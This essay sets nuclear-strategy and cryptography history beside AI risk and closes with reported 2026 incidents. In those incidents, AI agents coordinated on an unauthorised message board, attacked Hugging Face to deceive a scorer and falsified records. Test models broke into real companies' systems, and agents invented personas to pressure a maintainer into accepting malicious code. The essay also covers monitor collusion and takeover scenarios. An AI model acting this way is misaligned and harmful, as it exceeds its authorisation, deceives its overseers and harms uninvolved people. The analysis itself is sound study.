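In 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND how best to base the bombers of its Strategic Air Command (SAC) overseas. Most would be B-47 jets, which could fly out about 2,100 nautical miles and return, but their targets lay more than 3,000 miles from American bases. In a crisis, SAC planned to move the bombers from about 30 bases at home to roughly 70 abroad. According to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), the question went to Albert Wohlstetter, who had studied mathematical logic and worked in factory quality control during the war. He at first took it for a routine logistics problem.

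*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared possible bases by four distances: to the targets, to good entry points through Soviet defences, to sources of supply, and to the places from which the enemy could attack the base. The last distance caused the trouble, because moving bombers closer to the Soviet Union also moved them closer to Soviet bombers, and the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

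Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 bombers stand on 30 bases and one atomic bomb can wreck a base. Thirty bombs that reach their targets destroy the whole force. If the Air Force adds another 600 bombers to the same bases, the same 30 bombs destroy all 1,200. Wohlstetter's team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States in peace and war, and using overseas bases mainly for refuelling.

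Accounts of how the Air Force responded come mostly from Wohlstetter's side. According to Zarate and Sokolski, many officers resisted the findings at first, almost by reflex, and the team spent months briefing them. In a 1985 letter to The New York Review of Books, Wohlstetter recalled that SAC adopted the main recommendation in October 1953 and that the Air Force Council endorsed it a month later. Henry Rowen, one of his co-authors, wrote that the Air Force had accepted it and begun to act on it by the end of 1955. The team's April 1954 final report already called the old plan the "formerly programmed" system, which supports the earlier date for the decision, though changes at the bases may have taken longer.

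Air Force Magazine's *Overseas Bases in Unlimited War* countered that advanced bases were a threat that an enemy would have to destroy before launching an all-out attack. In RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter answered a general who had made the same objection, writing that he regarded the bases as "indispensable" and had discussed only one of their functions.

By then his team had also studied the bombers at home. Its RAND report, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), criticised war games that had reassured people at the highest levels. In these games a Soviet attack devastated the United States, but American bombers still took off and devastated the Soviet Union. The designers had fixed in advance how much warning SAC would get, and too often they sent the enemy straight into the defences, when a sensible enemy would have flown under or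 around them. elspood would recognise the mistake of testing the bomber force against an attacker who behaved as the defenders hoped. The team proposed about fifty remedies, including better radar cover and shelters for aircraft, at a cost of around 5% of planned spending on SAC and its defence.

They also warned against assuming that a rational enemy would never risk an attack. In November 1941, American staff officers thought a Japanese attack improbable because it would be so dangerous for Japan. Japanese planners had been debating whether their odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60. Most took the more pessimistic view, but Japan attacked anyway.

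Much of the officers' experience came from the Second World War, when it took many raids to put an air force out of action. American planners expected the Soviet Union to bomb cities and factories, as air forces had done in that war, and paid less attention to the threat of an attack on American bombers. Civilian theorists could make the same mistake. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, had called cities the natural target for atomic bombs.

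Wohlstetter's success depended less on abstract mathematics than his critics assumed. Lord Zuckerman, a scientist who had advised Allied air commanders during the war, complained in The New York Review of Books about people who wrote on nuclear strategy "with no direct experience of the subject". Wohlstetter replied that game theory had played no role in his study. One member of his team had been a combat bombardier and another a civil engineer who had built overseas bases, and they had spent years on fuel, spare parts, radar and repair. Zuckerman was unimpressed and cited a warning by Patrick Blackett, the physicist who helped to defeat the U-boats, that the answers from an abstract model depend on its assumptions. Blackett's warning is correct, but it applies equally to the war games the RAND team had criticised.

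### Just as many nuclear wars

Alain Enthoven, a young economist from RAND, took this style of analysis into the Pentagon in 1960 and soon became the best known of Defence Secretary Robert McNamara's analysts. Time's *Defense*, a profile of Enthoven at 32, reported that in the vocabulary of McNamara's "whiz kids", professional military "experience" often translated as "emotion". Fred Kaplan reports Enthoven's most quoted remark in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), a history of the RAND strategists. During an argument about nuclear war plans, Enthoven told an Air Force general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had.

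Enthoven was right that nobody had experience of an all-out nuclear war. But fighting one would have involved many tasks that officers performed every week, such as keeping aircraft ready, passing orders down a chain of command and coping when the radio failed, and the general could claim to know more about these. The same distinction applies to AI, since many people have experience of shutting down infected networks even though nobody has fought a superintelligent machine.

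In some of Enthoven's disputes, military officers agreed with the analysts. Much of the apparent conflict between analysts and officers was between the Air Force as an institution and anyone who checked its figures. Enthoven's office preferred the Navy's F-4 fighter to the Air Force's F-105, which was designed mainly to deliver nuclear weapons. He later wrote that while the official Air Force fought for its own aircraft, many of its pilots privately agreed with the analysts. American strategy in the 1950s assumed that Soviet land forces were overwhelmingly superior. In an interview with WGBH, Enthoven credited General Maxwell Taylor, among others, with asking how the Soviet Union could have such a vast army when its population was not much larger than America's.

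### Locks set to zero

The analysts were much less successful at finding out whether safeguards worked as designed. McNamara wanted locks on the Minuteman, the main American intercontinental missile, so that a crew could not launch one without a code from higher authority. An eight-digit lock has 100 million possible codes, so a planner might reasonably have thought the right one almost impossible to guess.

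Bruce Blair served as an Air Force launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to *Q&A* (Jacobson, 2018). In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), he described asking McNamara what he had believed about the locks in the 1960s. McNamara replied that he had personally seen to it that they were installed. Blair told him that SAC had set the code to eight zeros and that every crew knew it. By Blair's account, McNamara was shocked and wanted to know who had authorised it.

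In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) disputed this using the Air Force's own documents. Under the 1973 operating manual, the code switches were normally to be set at 00000000, and the launch checklist told a crew member to turn a single switch, with no step for entering a code. Unlock codes first appeared in the checklist in 1978. The change followed from a plan to save money, according to the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. The command wanted fewer crews, so it planned to let one officer sleep on duty. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, and the command compensated by removing the code from the launch centre and sending it only with a launch order.

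These documents strongly support Blair's main claim, that before 1977 the code did nothing to stop a crew from launching. The Air Force may have meant that a row of zeros on a panel was a default setting rather than a code, but in that case there was no working code. A launch still required two officers to turn their keys together and, normally, the agreement of a second crew elsewhere, so Blair's claim does not mean that one disturbed officer could have started a war. But a careful calculation of the risk that put the lock's chance of failure at one in 100 million would have been wrong by a factor of 100 million on that step.

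### Bears, cushions and false alarms

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used records of accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces to compare two theories about dangerous technology. According to one, organisations can become extremely reliable through training, backup systems and a strong commitment to safety. The other, held by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect each other too quickly for people to intervene. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better, even though Strategic Air Command had seemed like a good example of a reliable organisation.

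One of his cases took place on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots believed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

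In a more troubling case, a safeguard itself became dangerous. SAC kept a bomber armed with hydrogen bombs flying near its radar station at Thule in Greenland, so that if SAC lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether the cause was a Soviet attack or a communications failure. In January 1968, foam cushions that a crewman had put near a heating vent caught fire, and the bomber crashed a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the station and caused a nuclear explosion, SAC would have lost contact with both, as it expected to in a Soviet attack. RAND's analysts had recommended more warning systems and faster reactions, with good reason, but each new system could also interact with the others in ways nobody had planned.

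Practitioners could miss this. The people running the force were mostly confident in it, and secrecy made it hard for them to learn about each other's accidents. Blair (2014), discussing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, wrote that even presidents and defence secretaries were often unaware of the dangers. The Mail & Guardian reported that General Lee Butler, the last head of SAC, later said he had studied an "appalling array of accidents" involving nuclear weapons.

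None of these accidents started a war, and Sagan could not calculate how close any of them came. Optimists can point out that the safeguards held, but the absence of a war does not show that the risk was negligible. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 1.5% a year, there would still have been about an even chance of getting through 45 years without one.

This case most resembles AI in how safeguards fail. People who run AI laboratories also describe layers of protection, and an outsider can't easily tell whether staff have left one of them ineffective. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters on its models before the models attacked Hugging Face. The opponents are much less alike. American planners knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, because they had tested many, and they knew that the people in Moscow wanted to stay alive. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a superintelligent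 AI's abilities or aims.

### Two calculations about bombs

Physicists working on nuclear weapons also made two calculations that often come up in debates about AI. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to a group of theorists in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If the reaction released energy faster than it lost energy, it would spread around the world and kill everyone. Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely, and others kept working on the question. The Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945 did not ignite the atmosphere.

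Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report. They deliberately made assumptions that favoured the disaster, such as a higher rate of nitrogen reactions than anyone thought likely, and found that the burning air would still lose energy faster than it gained it. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

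The other calculation concerned Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, the more abundant of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. Instead, fast neutrons split it and produced extra tritium, which fed the fusion reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died later that year.

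Toby Ord discusses both cases in *The Precipice* (2020). They illustrate model uncertainty, since highly capable physicists were right about one question and badly wrong about another, though two cases are too few to show how often such calculations fail. The tasks also differed. To rule out the Trinity test igniting the atmosphere, the physicists only had to show that the reaction fell short of a threshold, and they could exaggerate every uncertain quantity in the dangerous direction. The Bravo team had to predict a particular number, and any reaction they left out would change it. Safety arguments about AI deserve more trust when they work like the Trinity calculation. But exaggerating the known quantities does not protect against a process nobody has thought of, and an unknown reaction in nitrogen could have invalidated the Trinity calculation as well.

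Military experience would not have helped with either problem. Seeing thousands of explosions would not have taught an officer about lithium-7, and nobody could have tested whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere without risking that outcome. People have to rely on theory to judge dangers like that one.

### The ciphers held and the banks lost money

Cryptography may suit mathematicians better than nuclear strategy does, because a cipher is a mathematical object. By the early 1990s, researchers had spent two decades designing ciphers and trying to break them. Banks used such ciphers to protect cash machines. When customers complained of withdrawals they had not made, British banks commonly told them that the system could not be at fault.

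Ross Anderson, who had studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked on bank security, collected cases of actual failures. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), he reported that criminals had hardly ever broken a cipher. They had exploited bad management and mistakes in how the systems were put together. Bank clerks had issued extra cards for customers' accounts. One small institution had given all its customers the same PIN because of a programming error. Another bank's branch manual included a secret test sequence that made a cash machine pay out ten banknotes, and some years later there was a sudden run of losses. Anderson concluded that the designers had used the wrong threat model, because they had prepared for attacks by brilliant mathematicians rather than theft by bank staff.

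Anderson argued that this happened because designers had very little information about how their products failed. After an air crash, investigators publish their findings and the whole industry learns from them. But banks and governments kept their failures secret, so designers continued to protect systems against the attacks they found interesting. Blair made a very similar complaint about the nuclear forces.

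Bruce Schneier came to agree. *Applied Cryptography*, his popular 1993 textbook, had presented mathematics as a more reliable way to protect people than the law. He wrote *Secrets and Lies* (2000) partly to correct that mistake. As a consultant, he had found that the weak points of real products were in the hardware, software, networks and users, not in the mathematics. He admitted that he had been "pretty naïve" to write about cryptography as if it were the whole answer.

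Schneier still accepted the mathematics. Good ciphers worked as their designers had promised, so thieves bypassed them. Similarly, an AI monitor that has been soundly proven to detect every forbidden action might still fail to prevent harm if an employee could turn it off, or if the wrong actions were forbidden.

### What a proof of security proves

Some cryptographers hoped to make the mathematics more reliable by attaching proofs to their designs. Such a proof usually shows that anyone who could break the scheme could solve a famous hard problem, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. Mathematicians have tried and failed to find a fast way to solve that problem, which gives people reason to trust the scheme. Cryptographers call this "provable security", though the security depends on the problem being hard, which nobody has proved.

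Neal Koblitz, a number theorist who helped invent a widely used type of encryption, and Alfred Menezes criticised the practice in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004. One of their examples was a method for preparing messages before encryption with RSA, the best-known system based on factoring. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published the method with a proof in 1994, and it had become part of industry standards. In 2001, after people had relied on the theorem for seven years, Victor Shoup found a gap in its proof. Other researchers soon supplied a new proof for the case of RSA, with a weaker guarantee, and nobody had broken the method itself.

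Koblitz and Menezes also pointed out that a correct proof can guarantee very little. Suppose the best known way of factoring a number takes 2⁸⁰ steps, and the proof turns any attack on the scheme into a way of factoring the number that takes 2⁶⁰ times as long. The theorem then rules out only attacks shorter than 2²⁰ steps, about a million, which an ordinary computer completes in a fraction of a second. The scheme may still be secure, but the proof gives almost no reason to think so. A buyer who reads only the words "provably secure" will not see how little the proof guarantees.

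Oded Goldreich, a founder of the theory that Koblitz and Menezes were criticising, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He wrote that it felt ridiculous to have to answer the claim that proofs are often of limited relevance to cryptography, and he accused the pair of misunderstanding the purpose of theoretical research in the field. He thought precise definitions and proofs were the only sound basis for knowing what a scheme achieves, and that people who misread a theorem should not blame the theorem for their mistake.

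Both sides were partly right, and later practice has drawn on both. For years, engineers had repaired TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, after researchers published attacks on it. For version 1.3, released in 2018, the designers invited academics to analyse the drafts, and one team using formal methods found a flaw that the designers fixed before release. The proofs didn't cover every error a programmer might make in implementing the protocol. They were useful because writing them required people to state exactly what the protocol should do, and nobody has an equally precise specification for a safe AI.

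### Twelve years of warning about MD5

Theorists recognized the weakness in MD5 before most practitioners did. MD5, a hash function that Ronald Rivest published in 1992, reduces any file to a 128-bit fingerprint. When an authority signs a digital certificate, which vouches for a website's identity, it actually signs the certificate's fingerprint. That is safe only if nobody can make a collision, which is two different files with the same fingerprint.

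In 1996 the German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin published a collision in the core component of MD5, but under conditions that differed from those of real use, so it did not let anyone forge anything. RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company co-founded by MD5's designer, Ron Rivest, advised against using MD5 in new products that depended on collision resistance, but saw no emergency for existing products. Many companies took this to mean that the problem was theoretical and kept using MD5.

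Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues announced collisions in the full MD5 function in 2004. Defenders of MD5 could still argue that two meaningless files with the same fingerprint harmed nobody. In December 2008 a team including Alexander Sotirov and Marc Stevens presented a forged certificate that would have let them impersonate almost any secure website, had they not set its expiry date in the past to prevent damage. About 9,000 of the roughly 30,000 certificates they had collected from the web still relied on MD5. The company that had issued most of those 9,000 stopped using MD5 within hours of the presentation, which suggests that it could have stopped years earlier.

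Microsoft immediately warned its customers about the attack, but one of its own licensing services was still using MD5 in 2012, when researchers discovered Flame, a spying program found mostly on computers in the Middle East. Flame's makers had used a collision to forge a Microsoft signature so that their program would pass as an official Windows update. Stevens found that they had used an unpublished variant of the attack, which meant that someone had been doing advanced mathematics in secret while practitioners were waiting for public evidence.

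A forged certificate appeared twelve years after Dobbertin's paper, and Flame was discovered four years after that. A company that ignored the 1996 warning suffered no harm for a long time, and the theorists could not have said when the harm would start. They were right that attacks on MD5 would improve and that companies should start replacing it while that was cheap.

People remember the warning about MD5 because it came true, but a published weakness does not by itself mean that disaster will follow. In 2011, three cryptographers published an attack on AES, the standard cipher that protects most of the world's data. The attack reduced the work of breaking the 128-bit version from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2¹²⁶. This was a real theoretical advance, but the attack still takes far longer than any computer could manage, and nobody has made it practical. Specialists could distinguish the two cases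 quite well because they could measure how far the best known attack was from a feasible one. Theorists who warn about AI have no such measure of how far an agent that cheats on a task is from one that could take over.

### What carries over to AI

In these disputes, theory was most useful when nobody had experienced the danger. Wohlstetter's team foresaw what atomic bombs would do to a crowded airfield, and Dobbertin saw that MD5 was weakening before anyone could exploit it. People who studied working systems were better at finding out whether the protections on paper existed in practice. Blair knew about the zeros on the launch panel because he had been in the room, and neither a formula nor a general's assurance would have revealed them. Anderson learned how banks lost money from reading about the cases.

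Several of the worst errors came from assumptions that people had stopped noticing, whatever their profession. Officers assumed that the enemy would bomb cities, physicists that lithium-7 was inert, and bank engineers that a thief would attack the cipher. The people who found such errors had often moved between theory and practice, like Anderson, who had a mathematics degree and files of fraud cases. For AI, this favours giving more weight to theorists on how a capable system might behave in situations nobody has seen, and to people with operational experience on whether its developers could stop it. It also suggests that most estimates of developers' ability to stop a system are too optimistic if they come from the developers' own descriptions of their safeguards. The cases can't supply a probability of extinction, because nobody in either field was estimating anything like it.

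Both fields could also fail repeatedly and learn from it, which people judging existential risk from AI may not be able to do. Cryptographers broke one another's designs, published the results and built better ones. The Bravo team learned about lithium-7 within minutes of the explosion, and their successors allowed for it. Nuclear planners had hundreds of weapons tests and a long series of near-accidents to learn from, though no all-out war, and secrecy kept many of the lessons from the people who needed them.

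AI developers can learn from small failures in the same way, but they could not learn from a permanent loss of control. Small failures are a good guide to that danger only if much more capable systems would fail for the same reasons. The bankers and bomber crews never had to worry that their opponent would change that much between failures.

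## Whether a danger must be demonstrated before it counts

Security practitioners tend to give little weight to an attack that nobody has carried out, which is why many companies kept using MD5 until somebody forged a certificate. Hackers have turned this habit into a rule called "POC or GTFO". POC stands for *proof of concept*, a working demonstration that someone can exploit a claimed weakness, and GTFO is a rude way of telling anyone without one to go away. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, the pseudonymous LessWrong author lc (2023) recommended the rule to people who worry about AI. ("Wordcel" is internet slang for someone who relies too much on being good with words.) Under the rule, a hacker who claims that a product has a flaw earns no credit, however good the argument, until someone has made the flaw work, ideally in a product that people use but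 at least in a toy program.

lc never says that the risk from AI is low. The post is about how a community should decide whose warnings to believe.

### Why untested warnings get too much credit

lc gives four reasons, and begins with memory. People remember warnings that came true and forget the others. A consultant who tells a hundred companies that hackers will break in looks wise after the first few break-ins, and nobody notices the companies where nothing happened. The safest way to build a reputation is therefore to list everything that could go wrong and collect the credit when part of the list comes true.

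Security researchers also have a financial incentive to make alarming predictions, which make them seem more important and raise their pay. A researcher who shows that a flaw is harmless gives journalists nothing to write about. The field also attracts people who already believe that poor security is a large social problem and hope to help solve it, so they are easy to persuade that some company's defences are terrible.

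lc considers the remaining reason the worst. Inexperienced attackers don't understand defenders, and it is easy to describe an attack that an average software engineer will find convincing. The attack then fails because somebody at the target had thought of it, often by way of a small technical detail that most people in the industry have never heard of. Newcomers are often shocked by how many of their attacks "almost" work.

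lc compares the result to what chess players call "seeing ghosts". A player who can't analyse a complicated position imagines threats that aren't there, defends against those, and loses the game.

Not all of this applies to AI. In a footnote, lc exempts alignment researchers from the charge about money, because they seem extraordinarily sincere and their funding hardly depends on how obvious the danger looks. The point about memory does apply, and the one about who joins the field probably does too, given how the AI safety community recruited its early members. But all four reasons concern how readily people believe warnings in general. They justify some suspicion of a warning from such a community, but they cannot show that a particular warning is false.

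### What building the attack teaches

lc illustrates the rule with an invented conversation about fingerd, a real program from the 1980s that told people on a network who was using a computer. Somebody at a party warns its developer that the programming language C makes it easy to let a message overrun the memory reserved for it. The partygoer guesses that an attacker could use this to overwrite the program's own instructions. The developer agrees to protect the instructions, and both are satisfied. Years later most of the internet goes down. The partygoer had been right that fingerd was vulnerable but wrong about how, so the two of them had blocked an attack that would hardly ever have worked.

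In the second version, the developer refuses to discuss the problem without a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks building one against a sample program, and learns that the original idea was mistaken and the real problem is worse. They then choose a better defence because they have a real attack to think about.

In lc's telling, the internet still goes down even with the better defence, because a sufficiently clever attacker finds a way round it. lc thinks the developer should have changed the language or the compiler so that no message could corrupt memory, which is what Yudkowsky's Coral would have advised. The real fingerd had a flaw of this kind, and in November 1988 a graduate student called Robert Morris released a worm that used it, among other methods, to disable thousands of computers.

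lc's own example of an overrated threat has aged badly. In the Rowhammer effect, a program reads one row of a memory chip over and over until bits in the neighbouring rows change. lc treats Rowhammer as the kind of discovery that usually fails in practice. But researchers had satisfied the rule years before lc wrote. A team at Google used the effect to take control of some laptops in 2015, and academics did the same with Android phones a year later. Manufacturers added protections, and researchers kept finding that they were incomplete. In 2025 a group from ETH Zurich and Google took over a computer with a newer type of memory in under two minutes. The same year, a team in Toronto changed a single bit in a graphics processor's memory and reduced an AI model's accuracy from about 80% to under 1%.

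lc was closer to the truth about the consequences. There is no well-known case of criminals using Rowhammer, presumably because they have easier ways in. So the attack was real all along, and it has mattered much less than the early headlines suggested. The first demonstrations were slow and unreliable, and anyone who judged the threat by those alone would have missed ten years of improvement.

### When the full demonstration would be the disaster

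Modellers can't accept the rule as it stands, because the only complete demonstration that AI can permanently disempower humanity would be for an AI to do it. One reviewer made the same objection in a mostly favourable retrospective on lc's post: "I wouldn't even want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence!"

How much a missing demonstration should reassure us depends on whether we could have expected one by now. Let p be the probability that a danger is real before anyone looks for it, and d the chance that a serious search would have produced a demonstration if it is real. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

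p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a website has a flaw. A skilled tester might have a 90% chance of making the flaw work if it exists, so a failed attempt lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%. Nobody can yet build a superintelligent AI to see whether it turns on people. If the chance of convincingly demonstrating that danger is only 5% even when it is real, a failed search lowers 50% to about 49%. Requiring a demonstration therefore works well for claims about existing systems but poorly for claims about systems that don't exist yet. This doesn't help the theorist justify starting at 50%, though, because someone who thought the original argument warranted only 1% would still be at about 1% after the failed search.

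Who makes the confident claim also matters. In a later forum debate about lc's rule, one commenter said that if a critic claims a program has a particular flaw, its developer can reasonably ask for proof. But if the developer claims the program almost certainly has no serious flaws, the commenter argued, the critic can doubt it without an exploit, because so many developers have said this and been wrong. Another commenter replied that AI had no comparable history of confident developers and spectacular failures. That reply was fair in 2023 but is much weaker after the summer of 2026.

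Security specialists don't always wait for an exploit either. Another participant in the debate pointed out that cryptographers held a conference in 2006 on ciphers that could resist quantum computers, when the best demonstration was a machine that had factored 15 into 3 and 5. But they had Peter Shor's 1994 proof that a large enough quantum computer could factor huge numbers quickly, which is more precise than any result theorists of AI risk have. The cryptographers therefore knew what such a machine would break, and were unsure only whether anyone could build it.

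The reviewer proposed a gentler version of the rule: "POC || admit you're unsure". Under this version, a laboratory experiment in which a model cheats or deceives counts as evidence for that part of the danger, and people label the rest as argument. The reviewer thought the field had improved over the previous two years by relying more on demonstrations, in policy work and public advocacy as well as technical research.

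This works only if people also pay attention to demonstrations that fail. One commenter complained about the response to tests of a feared failure in which a trained system develops a hidden optimiser with its own aim. A simple first experiment seemed to confirm the fear, but the effect disappeared in a more realistic version, and the commenter said hardly anyone shared that result. If so, people in AI safety remember results as selectively as lc said people in computer security do.

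### Three tests that went wrong

In July 2026 three organisations received unintended demonstrations of danger, the largest of which was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour back to May, when agents in training began leaving each other messages without permission. An internal team saw some of this late that month. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests.

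METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research sent three people to study what the agents did next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model accounted for roughly 95% of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

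Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but the agents already had a general way to produce the answers. They expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained them properly. OpenAI added that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Like lc's partygoer, outsiders had correctly recognized that there was a problem but misidentified it. A company that believed the early accounts might have locked up the answers and left the scorer exposed.

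The tasks contributed to the incident. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for another way, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Agents falsified records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all as small and obvious trials. When agents explained in their reasoning why they wanted to tamper with the records, they wrote about deceiving the scorer rather than people.

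Wijk and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their investigation. There was too much material to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies from the model but could not rule them out. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of how training produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to answer both.

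After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a simulation. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

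The three models involved behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real in all four of its runs and continued. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). That description fits the newest model well but is less convincing for Opus 4.7, since a human tester who realised that the database belonged to a real company would have had an obvious reason to stop.

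The 19 unauthorised actions mentioned earlier, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI disclosed them in August. The run counts in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) imply that, of the two models responsible, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These runs were not fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

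AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave real people alone. Mistakes in the instructions also made some tasks look impossible, though some agents behaved the same way when their instructions were correct. AISI could not say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It said that this kind of unrequested deception in pursuit of an agent's goal had until recently been "largely theoretical".

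All three organisations were seeking proofs of concept to find out whether models could carry out serious cyberattacks, and they switched off some protections to get an accurate answer. The tests then affected people who had never agreed to take part. This supports the modellers' objection on a small scale, since demonstrating a dangerous ability can itself do the damage. Here the damage was limited and people could learn from it.

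### What each side had said beforehand

lc's warning about vague predictions applies to both modellers and practitioners. "AI will do something dangerous" and "somebody will set something up wrongly" were both safe bets, so the people who made such predictions deserve credit only for the details.

Some theorists had made specific predictions. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote that even a chess-playing AI, if built without special precautions, would resist shutdown, break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources at other people's expense. In 2026 agents did break into other machines. They also collected passwords and administrator rights that were useful for many purposes, as one would expect from instrumental convergence, and OpenAI found agents that had stopped working on their own task to gather these for the group. But Anthropic found no evidence that its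 models had copied themselves elsewhere or pursued goals of their own.

The 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne comes closer to what happened. They had argued that an advanced agent would try to control the process that rewards it, and here hundreds of agents attacked an outside company to deceive a scorer. The agents also reasoned at length about what the scorer would accept, which counts somewhat against Turner's view that trained systems need not care about reward. But they were trying to pass a test, a much smaller aim than protecting a stream of reward forever against all human interference.

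That paper and the theorem about power-seeking both describe a single agent pursuing its own reward, so neither would have led anyone to expect agents that sacrificed their own score for strangers. OpenAI suspects that this behavior came from training models to work in teams. It also casts doubt on Barak's calculation about AI monitors, which assumed that they would not collude with the systems they watch. The agents at OpenAI were not monitors, but they were separate copies with different tasks, and over 90% of those on the message board joined the attack once it was under way.

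The practitioners' predictions were older and more general. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described how hard it is to confine a program, because it may pass information through parts of a system that nobody intended for communication. Anderson found in 1993 that banks lost money through bad management and faulty installation rather than broken ciphers, and elspood wrote in 2022 that security doesn't happen by accident. Anthropic's incidents closely fit Anderson's pattern. AISI similarly admitted in its report that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved.

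None of these practitioners had said that an isolated program would organise a group to escape, and the theorists had mostly ignored whether people would isolate it properly. Proper isolation would have contained the agents at OpenAI whatever they were trying to do, and even on badly isolated machines they would have done little harm if they had kept to their instructions. Of the three questions, the theorists did better on whether an AI would try to get unauthorised access, and the practitioners did better on whether people would prevent it.

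### One attack, several verdicts

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, was more alarmed after the investigation. Writing for herself, she said that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but found over a thousand working together. Compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought that within another six months agents could probably maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Newer models might then help to conceal and extend it as the company handed more of its work to them.

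Cotra's 50% is a distance on a scale she does not define, so it should not be read as a probability of takeover. The incident is strong evidence for the beginning of her story, in which agents cooperate without permission on a large project, but much weaker evidence that they could hide from people looking for them. She concedes that these agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky. A security tester would want a demonstration that agents can hide, but Cotra worries that agents which had learned to hide would give no such warning.

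OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Security specialists put more weight on failures by the people in charge. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to serious gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. The most worrying fact for anyone estimating whether people would stop a hostile AI is that OpenAI took until 19 July to recognise what was happening, even though the agents did little to hide from people. AISI did better, stopping its tests within about an hour of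 an alarm, although the agents had by then been misbehaving for up to three days.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, as saying that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, fairly cautiously. He said this although he might have had the most reason to describe the agents as enemies. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) likewise wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", and he emphasised the missing safety filters. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) concluded from AISI's instructions that the agents had broken no rules and had only found loopholes. A reader of his blog, Jakub Narębski, blamed the organisers for letting the agents write to the internet at all.

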